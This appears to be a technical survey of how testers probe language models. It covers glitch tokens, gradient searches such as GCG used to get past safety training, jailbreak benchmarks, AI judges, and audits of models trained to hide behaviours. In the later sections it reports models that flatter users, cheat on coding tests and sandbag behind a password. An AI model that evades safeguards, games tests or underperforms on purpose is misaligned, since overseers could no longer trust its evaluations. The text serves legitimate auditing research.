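The other kind of embedding is part of the language model being tested. The model's first layer is a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and each row is the vector the model uses in place of that token. Llama 3's table has 128,256 rows. These rows are particularly useful for finding one kind of failure, but no ordinary API returns them, so a tester needs at least part of the weights to read them.

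### Finding under-trained tokens

Developers often build a tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever appear in training. A model that encounters one of these under-trained tokens, usually called glitch tokens, may invent things, produce garbled text or fail to repeat the token. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced another, "Ostschwizertütsch" in the coding model StarCoder2, to a single file of solutions to a word game.

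Land and Bartolo find them in three steps.

1. They remove tokens that they can't test with a normal prompt, such as fragments of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from any text.
2. They rank the remaining tokens by the length of their rows in the table, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. When a token appears in the training text, training adjusts its row. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. If a token never appears, weight decay is the only thing that changes its row, so the row shrinks towards zero. The shortest rows are therefore the most suspicious.
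3. They take the top 2% of suspects and prompt the model to repeat each one. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% on every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

In the second step, models that use the same table to read tokens and to score possible next tokens need a different measure. Training lowers a token's score whenever it is not the right answer, which pushes the rows of tokens that are never right in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens they know to be unused, then look for other rows that point the same way.

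On the open model OLMo, testing the 993 most suspicious tokens confirmed 175 as under-trained, while testing all 49,575 confirmed 191. Using the embedding table to choose which tokens to test therefore found 92% of the under-trained tokens with 2% of the tests. This inside information reduced the number of tests per token found by a factor of about 46.

This saves little money, however, because a vocabulary is small enough to test in full. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open-weight models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 tokens. At GPT-4.1's API prices, running one of these tasks on all of them would cost about $45, against 90 cents for the top 2%, if each query uses 20 tokens and each reply 10. If the model wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the costs would be about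 $12,000 and $240. Some failures may require two particular tokens side by side. There are about 62 billion pairs, and testing them all would cost around $11 million even without reasoning. The embedding table might not help narrow that search, since both tokens could have normal rows.

Testing the replies also finds failures that checking the table would probably miss. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks, and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's tokens met that definition. Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. Much of the gap must come from the different definitions, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. But in a sample from five models, 70.7% of the glitch tokens also caused a mistake in at least one everyday task, such as copying a text or completing a name in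 code. One model correctly described the icon library "fort awesome" when the name had a space in it, but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safeguards. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4%. Splitting the same text into other tokens reduced this to 6.1%, so the glitch tokens themselves seem to have caused most of the unsafe replies.

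The table used for scoring next tokens can also reveal the opposite problem, that a model saw certain words too often in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses this table's main directions of variation without running the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the strongest directions corresponded to groups of ethically concerning words, which suggests that these words were common in the training data. A tester with only API access might not think to ask about them.

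Testers can sometimes use findings from open models to test closed ones. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open-weight models have used GPT-4's. Land and Bartolo tried tokens that were under-trained in those models on OpenAI's models, and found that every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. The approach worked less well on Claude. Using the tokenizer Anthropic had released for Claude 2, they found several tokens that caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. A tester who doesn't know a model's vocabulary has no list of tokens to try, no matter how many queries they can make.

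## What gradients and activations add to the search for inputs

A tester can use log-probabilities to see whether a new wording makes a failure more likely, but only after trying it. With gradients, a tester can estimate the effect of every possible replacement first and try only the most promising ones. Researchers have used activations to measure how varied a set of tests is, and to estimate how likely a failure is before anyone has found an input that causes it. Ordinary APIs return neither gradients nor activations, so outsiders can use these methods only on open-weight models or with the developer's help.

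### Ranking replacements with a gradient

*HotFlip* (2017) describes the basic method for text. It used gradients to choose which characters to change so that a text classifier would make a mistake, and later work applied the same idea to whole tokens. The tester first picks a score to raise, such as the log-probability of "yes" when a customer asks the pharmacy assistant whether a double dose is safe. The tester then calculates the gradient g of that score with respect to the embedding of one token in the prompt. If the current token w has embedding e_w and a possible replacement w′ has embedding e_w′, the estimated change in the score is

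(e_w′ − e_w) · g

The dot means that the tester multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results.

Suppose the prompt is "Is a double dose safe?" and the tester wants to replace "safe". Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but let these have only two, x and y. The embedding of "safe" is (1, 0), where the log-probability of "yes" is −13.8 and its gradient is (2, −1). The embedding of "okay" is (1.5, 0.2), which differs from that of "safe" by (0.5, 0.2), so the estimated change in log-probability is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8. To check the estimates, suppose also that the log-probability in this invented model is exactly 4x − x² − y − 16.8.

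| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (1.2, −0.1) | +0.5 | +0.46 |
| okay | (1.5, 0.2) | +0.8 | +0.55 |
| harmful | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| Tuesday | (4, −2) | +8 | −1 |

The estimates are good for the three words close to "safe" and badly wrong for "Tuesday", which is far away. The predicted increase of 8 would make "yes" about 3,000 times as likely, but the replacement cuts its probability to about a third. The gradient gives the slope only at "safe", and the slope changes on the way to "Tuesday". With an image, an attacker can avoid this problem by changing each pixel very slightly and then calculating a new gradient, but a tester who changes text has to jump all the way to another token.

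Testers therefore use the estimates only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each and keep the one with the best actual score. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) tries the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each position. In the example, trying the top two would be enough to reject "Tuesday" and choose "okay".

Even a rough shortlist saves a lot of work. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that the estimates require one run of the model and one gradient calculation. Testing every single-token replacement in a 20-token passage would take about 2.6 million runs with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. However, each estimate covers only one replacement. Adding "not" to a question or changing "safe" to "unsafe" reverses its meaning, but doing both restores it, so summing the two estimates would give the wrong answer.

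### Using the method in an audit

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, turned this kind of search into an auditing tool. The auditor writes a formula, φ(x, o), that gives a high number when prompt x and output o together make up the failure. For example, φ could be high when the prompt is in French and the output is in English. The search then looks for a prompt and an output that maximise

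φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

where p(o | x) is the probability that the model gives output o after prompt x, and λ sets how much this counts. The second term is needed because the search changes the output as well as the prompt. Without it, the search could pair any French prompt with any English text, whether or not the model would ever write it.

The ARCA algorithm changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to rank the possible replacements, calculates the exact score for the top-ranked ones and keeps the one that scores highest. It differs from earlier methods in two ways. It averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, because a gradient taken at one token is a poor guide to distant tokens. It also reads the probabilities of output tokens directly from a run of the model, because the gradient of the log-probability reflects how an output token affects later ones, but not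 how likely the model was to write it. For the last output token, that gradient is zero.

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. One task was to find a prompt that produced a given toxic comment of up to three tokens. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time for the three-token comments that at least one method managed to produce. AutoPrompt, which uses a single gradient, succeeded 29% of the time, and GBDA, which searches over mixtures of tokens, 4%. A harder task was to find any harmless prompt that led to any toxic output. ARCA did this reliably, but AutoPrompt never did. Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to the probabilities that ARCA reads directly, so gradients alone were not enough even for someone with the weights.

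The search also found failures that an auditor might not think to look for. Some French prompts led GPT-2 to continue in English, and "Florida governor" led it to name Rick Scott, who no longer held the office. But many of the prompts were close to gibberish unless the search objective included a term that rewarded natural text. The prompts were also at most eight tokens long, far shorter than most conversations with a chat model.

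The auditor has to express the failure as a formula, and a strong search will find the errors in that formula. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, the search returned non-toxic text that the network rated as toxic. They replaced the network with a simpler score that added up the toxicity of individual words. A search that only samples ordinary prompts is less prone to this problem because it doesn't select for inputs that the oracle gets wrong.

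### Testing the search on problems with known answers

If a gradient search finds nothing, either the model is sound or the search is too weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that the search method ARCA made Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic replies, produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, they tested the search methods on problems known to have a solution.

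The researchers built the problems on GPT-2 by brute force. GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", for example, but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it is likely to write a closing bracket instead. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded which next tokens appeared. They chose outputs that occurred about once in a million tries. A search method passed if it found any sequence that produced the same output, not only the one they had found. The table shows how often the methods passed when they could change as many tokens as the brute-force search had, or several times as many.

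| Tokens the method could change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The researchers kept only the problems that brute force had solved, so its perfect score doesn't show that random search is better than gradient search. The test does show how often a gradient search could miss an existing failure, since an auditor who ran ARCA on one of these problems would have found nothing about nine times in ten.

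Carlini and colleagues concluded that the low success rate on Vicuna was no evidence of safety. They conjectured that a better search would succeed, partly because attacks through images, which can be changed in small steps, succeeded every time on the models they tested. GCG, a stronger gradient method also published in 2023, soon confirmed the conjecture and showed that the safety training of language models was brittle.

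Tests with known answers have the same weakness as planted software bugs, which Bundt and colleagues found to be much easier to find than real ones. A closing bracket after "Barack" is odd but harmless, and a method that can find it may still miss a dangerous reply that depends on a long conversation. Failing such an easy test is therefore more informative than passing it. Researchers have since improved the methods behind the 2023 pass rates, so an auditor using a newer method should rerun such a test on a model similar to the one under audit.

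### Gradients, queries and human testers compared

Researchers have since compared many more search methods, mostly by trying to get past models' safeguards. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 methods on four open-weight models, giving each method the same amount of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. It also compared an automated search with human testers on 29 scenarios with AI agents.

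| Comparison | Search | What it could read | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Best gradient method | Gradients and token probabilities | 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per run | Average rank about 3 of 14 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | GCG | Gradients and token probabilities | Same | Average rank about 4.5 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Random numbers in place of the gradient | Token probabilities | Same | Average rank about 5 |
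| Nasr and colleagues | Automated search | Replies and actions, and some filters' scores | Up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% of scenarios |
| Nasr and colleagues | Human testers as a group | Replies, actions and reasoning | Usually fewer than 500 people per scenario | 100% of scenarios |

The third row is the most surprising. When Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the gradient in the best method with random numbers, it did about as well as GCG, the usual choice for testing safeguards. The two differed by about half a rank, and a difference had to be at least 1.48 ranks to be statistically significant. The gradient did help the best method, which came about two ranks ahead of the random version, although the two versions also tried different numbers of candidates at each step. Ranks also measure how consistently one method beats another but not the size of its advantage.

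So gradients seem to add less than one might expect once the tester can read the model's probabilities. This doesn't help API customers much, because the random version still needs the probability of a whole reply chosen by the tester, which ordinary APIs don't provide. The comparison doesn't measure how much worse a tester does without both gradients and probabilities.

Nasr and colleagues address that question more directly, but they used a gradient method on only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time. A method based on reinforcement learning, which used probabilities but not gradients, reached 98%. They consider current gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend searching over text directly. In their automated search on agents, they also found log-probabilities of little use, and relied on comments and scores from a second model. This is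 consistent with the problem with long answers, since an agent may write and do a lot before it takes the harmful action.

The comparison favored people, because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, while the automated search had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would have done considerably better with several independent runs. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A large group of people is clearly a strong test, but the average tester may be no better than the automated search.

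Results with fewer attempts support the same conclusion. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid testers made an average of 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini and succeeded on 36% of 271 tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker that adapts to the model's replies succeeds more often than repeated sampling with the same number of queries. Feedback from ordinary replies therefore helps even without access to gradients or activations.

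However, GCG in its original form scores 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one 20-token passage. That total is 320 times the limit on the automated search in the 29 scenarios. Scoring a candidate takes less computation than running an agent through a task, so the gap in computation is smaller, but a gradient search still uses a lot of it for a single finding. It makes most sense when the failure is serious, people have failed to find it, and the auditor can describe it as a short piece of text.

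### Looking for a counterpart to code coverage

Gradients help a tester pursue a chosen failure. Fuzzers use coverage to favor inputs that do something new, even if nobody knows what the failure will look like. A language model runs nearly all of its code on the first prompt, so researchers have looked for something other than code to measure coverage by.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons, the small units whose outputs make up a network's activations. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. For example, if one input activates the first and second of a network's four neurons, and another activates the second and third, the two inputs together cover 75%. In three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. New tests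 could therefore still increase neuron coverage, unlike code coverage.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) applied the whole fuzzing loop to neural networks, keeping inputs that increased a measure of coverage. Other researchers refined the unit of coverage. One version splits each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and others count combinations of neurons.

An active neuron is much weaker evidence of thorough testing than an executed line of code. Code that never runs has definitely not been tested, but a neuron takes part in many calculations, and a failure may depend on an unusual combination of neurons. Ordinary inputs may activate each of those neurons separately, so a test set could cover every neuron and still miss the combination.

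Studies soon found evidence against the idea. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found what its title states. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that raising neuron coverage could produce test sets that exposed fewer defects and contained less natural inputs.

These studies mostly concerned networks that classify images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on language models, including relatively old ones such as GPT-2. The increase in coverage differed by only 0.32% between inputs that caused errors and inputs with random noise, so coverage was responding to almost any new input, whether or not it revealed a fault. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more inputs that caused errors, a gain the paper gives as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction.

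Recording the outputs of all the neurons in a large model takes a lot of computation, and Ren and colleagues doubt that the small gain usually justifies it. Neuron coverage measures were better indicators of whether a test set was varied. They rose with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 experimental settings, and with the number of categories represented in 30 of 33. Testers with only API access can get a rough measure of variety from a commercial embedding model, so they lose little by not having neuron coverage.

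### Estimating a failure without finding it

Activations may be more useful for estimating how often a rare failure occurs. If a model produces a certain token after one in 100 million ordinary prompts, finding one case by sampling would take about 100 million queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes two alternatives.

The first, importance sampling, searches for prompts that cause the output and then corrects for having searched. If the search produces a certain prompt 1,000 times as often as ordinary use does, each occurrence of that prompt counts as a thousandth of one. This works if the search finds the relevant prompts, but if it finds none, the estimate is likely to be zero even though the failure exists.

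The second method doesn't need an example of the failure. One version, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works as follows.

1. The researchers run the model on ordinary prompts and record its activations just before the last layer turns them into token scores.
2. They rescale the activations to remove correlations, then split each one into a part that points towards the rare token and a part that doesn't.
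3. They combine the first part from each prompt with the second part from every other prompt, and calculate how often the combination would make the rare token the most likely one.

Ten thousand prompts provide about 100 million combinations, so the method can estimate the probability of an output that none of the prompts produced. The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently, which the rescaling doesn't guarantee. For example, if a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, it has no correlation with its square, even though the number determines the square. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, identifies such dependence as a source of bias.

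The method also applies only to a single token, so it can't directly estimate how often a model gives reckless medical advice in a long reply. It gives the auditor an estimate but no prompt that the developer could use to reproduce the failure. Unlike API-only testing, it can still provide evidence about a failure too rare for the tester to observe. An open-weight model can't substitute for the closed one, since the estimate would apply only to the open model.

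### Borrowing an open model

A surrogate can be very useful for finding inputs, however, because prompts found with its gradients may also work on the closed model. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce particular toxic comments and sent them to GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 gave the same first token for half of them and a toxic reply for 20%.

A 20% success rate is poor for an attacker who needs one particular prompt to work, but excellent for an auditor, who would find a failure about once every five queries to the closed model. If ordinary prompts caused the same failure once in a million tries, the surrogate would cut the number of queries needed to find it by a factor of 200,000. The auditor also has to run the search on the open model, but can reuse the results on many closed models.

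The tester can also use an open model to learn which parts of a prompt matter. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, found that scores read from the activations of different open models ranked prompts similarly by how likely a model was to refuse them, with rank correlations often near 0.9. Using an open model as a guide, they got past safeguards 90% of the time, with over 70% fewer queries than competing methods. The correlation may make the models look more alike than they are, because the prompts included both plainly harmful requests and harmless ones, and any two models that can tell these apart will produce similar rankings. An auditor looking for unusual failures needs the models to agree on borderline cases, which is harder.

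Failures are most likely to carry over from a surrogate to the closed model when they have the same cause in both. Two models trained on similar web pages may repeat the same false claim or offensive association, and two that use the same tokenizer may mishandle the same glitch tokens. Failures that come from one developer's own training data, safety training or filters are much less likely to appear in a surrogate, and a backdoor planted in the closed model would not appear there at all.

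One remedy is to make the surrogate more like the target. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* ran the gradient search on a model that imitated a closed translation system. Imitating a general chat model is far harder because it does much more than translate. Developers may also try to prevent imitation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting a model's output so that another model learns less from it, and one of its methods uses the same gradient formula to choose which tokens to replace.

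The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. This lag matters little for failures that persist from one generation of models to the next, as GPT-2's toxic associations did, but it matters more for failures that require a new ability. If a closed model is the first that can recognise a certain kind of test or carry out a long cyberattack, researchers can't use an open model to study how the closed one might misuse that ability. A suitable surrogate may become available a few months later, but by then people will already have been using the closed model, and its developer may have replaced it. Surrogates are therefore better suited to rechecking models already in use than to finding a model's new risks before its release.

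## Failures that the output does not show

Coverage, log-probabilities and gradients help a tester reach a failure, but they don't help if the oracle then passes it. Internal access to a system can also help the tester recognise failures, because it lets them check things that never appear in the output. Software testers depend on this for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. Such an error often crashes a program on a desktop computer, but on a simpler device the program may appear to keep running normally.

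### The same memory errors on four machines

In *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash*, Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018) measured how much the machine affects whether a memory error shows. They planted five kinds of memory error in each of two widely used libraries, the XML parser expat and the encryption library mbed TLS. They then triggered all ten errors on each of four machines: a small computer running desktop Linux, a home router with a reduced version of Linux, an internet camera with a simpler operating system, and a development board with no operating system.

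| Machine | Crashed or rebooted promptly | Crashed later or froze | Kept running but gave wrong results | Showed no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Linux | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Development board | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Desktop Linux has several defences that turn memory errors into crashes. A hardware unit blocks access to addresses outside the program's memory, and the standard C library checks its records of which memory is in use. The router has the hardware unit but a smaller C library, so some errors caused a crash only later, often when the program was closing. By then a fuzzer may have sent many more inputs, making it hard to identify the one responsible.

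On a desktop, a hardware unit detects a write to address zero, and the program crashes at once. The camera and the board have no such unit. On the board, the write changed memory that the running software didn't depend on. On the camera, it damaged the operating system, and the camera froze for a few seconds and rebooted.

People who fuzz such devices usually check after each input that the device still answers properly. Muench and colleagues tried this on the board in hour-long sessions in which about 1%, 5% or 10% of the inputs corrupted memory. The check detected only 39% to 43% of these inputs. It could recognise two of the five kinds of error, which would give a detection rate of 40% if all five were equally common. More inputs would not have improved the rate, because the fuzzer was already triggering the errors that the check missed.

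### Checks that make silent errors visible

The researchers then ran the board's software in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, where they could follow every instruction and memory access. They wrote six checks. One tests whether each read or write falls in a valid region of memory, and another tracks the blocks of memory the program has reserved and released. A third checks for user input where only the program's own formatting instructions belong. The other three monitor the stack, where a program keeps its local variables and the addresses it returns to.

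Two of the stack checks were redundant, so the combined runs used four checks, which together detected every input that corrupted memory. The best single check caught only about 80% in the fully emulated sessions, even with the test of the device's answers running alongside it. The researchers planted five kinds of error and chose the checks with those in mind, so the result doesn't show that they would catch every memory error in real software.

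Even with all four checks running, the emulator was faster than the real board when no input caused an error, processing 25,557 inputs an hour against 14,269. When one input in ten caused an error, it was slower, at 3,727 against 7,067, because it restarted after each detection. The main obstacle is building the emulator, which has to imitate all the hardware that the software uses. When the emulator instead passed hardware requests to the real board, it processed only about 166 inputs an hour.

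Software developers use the same idea in tools called sanitizers, which add instructions to a program that check its memory accesses and report violations as they happen. AddressSanitizer adds them during compilation, so it needs the source code. Valgrind's Memcheck works on the compiled program. In *µSBS*, Salehi, Hughes and Crispo show the need for such checks with a flaw in a Broadcom Wi-Fi chip that lets an attacker write past the end of a 256-byte block of memory. The chip kept working normally when they exploited the flaw. Their tool adds checks directly to the compiled software of such devices, and they applied it to 11 real examples. They object that Muench and colleagues' method takes a lot of manual analysis for each new device and still misses some errors and reports others that don't exist.

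A sanitizer changes which runs count as failures but doesn't generate inputs. Random testing with a sanitizer can therefore expose errors that a well-guided fuzzer without one would miss. Comparisons of search speed leave out this benefit of inside access.

Sanitizers can also apply an exact rule, because writing outside the memory a program has reserved is an error whatever the program is for. Nobody knows of a pattern of activations that always means a model is doing something wrong, so testers of language models have to rely on judgement or indirect signs.

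### AI judges as an oracle

For a tester with API-only access, the oracle is often a second language model that reads each reply and decides whether it is a failure. Its mistakes affect the measured failure rate in a predictable way. Let f be the true rate, t the share of real failures that the judge flags, and a the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

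r = f · t + (1 − f) · a

of all replies, so the true rate is f = (r − a) / (t − a).

Suppose a judge flags 5% of the pharmacy assistant's replies, catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. The true failure rate is then about 2.6%. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones instead, the true rate is about 1.3%, so one percentage point of uncertainty about the judge can halve the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for both kinds of error and allows their rates to differ between groups of replies. It reports that most existing evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

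In terms of the formula, a failure is silent when t equals a, which happens when the judge can't distinguish failing replies from acceptable ones. The judge then flags the same share of replies whatever the true failure rate is, and the correction can't recover that rate because it would divide by zero.

AI judges make many mistakes even when failures are visible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them on replies from four open-weight models that researchers had attacked in five ways. One AI judge first picked out replies that it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. The people found only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%, even though they counted a reply as harmful if its instructions would not have worked. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other AI judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average.

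That result makes judges look worse than they would on ordinary replies. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so the others saw mainly the replies that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Nobody labelled the replies that the first judge judged harmless, so the study can't show how many failures that judge missed.

False alarms especially affect repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, and a tester collects 10,000 harmless replies to the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that resends a request in thousands of variants, benefited disproportionately from such errors. Very high success rates for that attack are therefore doubtful unless people have checked the replies counted as successes.

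False alarms also outnumbered misses in *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take audio input. People checked 500 verdicts and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly. But misses may be more common on other kinds of requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. The pharmacy assistant's mistakes are probably closer to bad financial advice than to violence.

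An auditor who reads only the replies that the judge flagged will find its false alarms but not its misses. Reading a random sample of the replies that the judge passed would correct this, provided the auditor can recognise the failure.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

When even an expert can't recognise a failure in the reply, the tester has to either get the model to write something more revealing or look inside the model. Researchers compare these options by training a model to hide something and asking an auditor to find it.

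In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction is. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from the results of one tool and the trained model's reply to a direct question about it.

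The most effective tools used only text. In one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can work because training may have taught the model to keep the secret only when it writes as the assistant. With such tools, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, although the researchers got better results when they wrote the beginning of the reply and also asked for the word in another language.

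Tools that read activations also helped, but less. One applies the model's last layer to activations from a middle layer to show which words the model would predict at that point. Another, a sparse autoencoder, splits the activations into features that people can label. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no information about it.

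In an earlier draft of the study, reading activations worked extremely well for finding the secret word. The researchers had trained that model without unrelated conversations, and its activations were biased towards the secret all the time. This advantage disappeared when they mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated examples. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which studied the same kind of word game, had also found that the hidden word often stood out in the activations.

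The best tools in this study work through text and don't require the weights, but some API customers may still be unable to use them. Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds tokens to the model and samples the next ones, even if the tester writes part of the model's reply or makes it continue the user's message. Under the stricter definition of API-only access, the API accepts only finished messages from the user, so the tester can't do either.

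### Which tools helped an auditing agent

In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

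| Extra tool | What it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of plain text | Prompts without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many continuations of the user's messages | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose beginnings the tool chose | Writing part of the reply | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Access to activations | 22.3% |

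In the three successful set-ups, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the agent received all the results together. When the agent used the same three techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The gain therefore came from combining many varied inputs, as a fuzzer generates, with a form of access that let them get around the tested model's training not to confess.

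Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by more than three percentage points. Pushing the activations towards honesty made the results worse because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

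Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the agent couldn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the autoencoder found features about AI regulation, and the agent found a bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Two of the text-based tools raised that to 15.

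*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, describes a similar game for human auditors, with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. That count doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, since a team with both might find an objective by searching the data alone.

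AuditBench provides some indirect evidence on this question, because its agent could not search the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find this. One tool made the model continue the user's messages, and the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. With this tool, the agent discovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Reading the training data would probably have revealed this more directly. For behaviours that come from a distinctive set of examples, access to the data may be more useful than access to the weights.

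### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it performs badly on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting this in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed deliberately, and a second team had to identify those two.

One of the underperforming models, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless its prompt contained a password. When the researchers asked Cedar to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 without the password and correctly answered 11 with it. The first team had trained Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for every token, so checking log-probabilities would probably not have revealed the imitation either. The other underperforming model, Oak, did worse only on hacking exercises, and only when the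 descriptions of its tools had the usual indentation.

The auditors had the weights of all five models. In the first phase, which allowed 160 hours of work, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five correctly. They concluded that only Cedar was fit for release and estimated a chance above 90% that each of the three harmless models was underperforming. One of these three, Yew, was the auditors' small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing.

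The activations did contain a useful signal. The auditors had trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and it gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But it also reacted to double negatives, a habit the first team had added to two other models as a distraction. A high score was therefore harder to interpret than a sanitizer's warning, and the auditors didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it.

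In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained models on a single correct solution to a task at a time and checked whether their scores on similar tasks jumped. Cedar's did, so the auditors raised their estimate of the chance that it was underperforming from 25% to 96%. They had no time to try this on Yew or with a hacking exercise. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score, so they wrongly became less suspicious of it. Their final score was two out of five. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one solved hacking exercise would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

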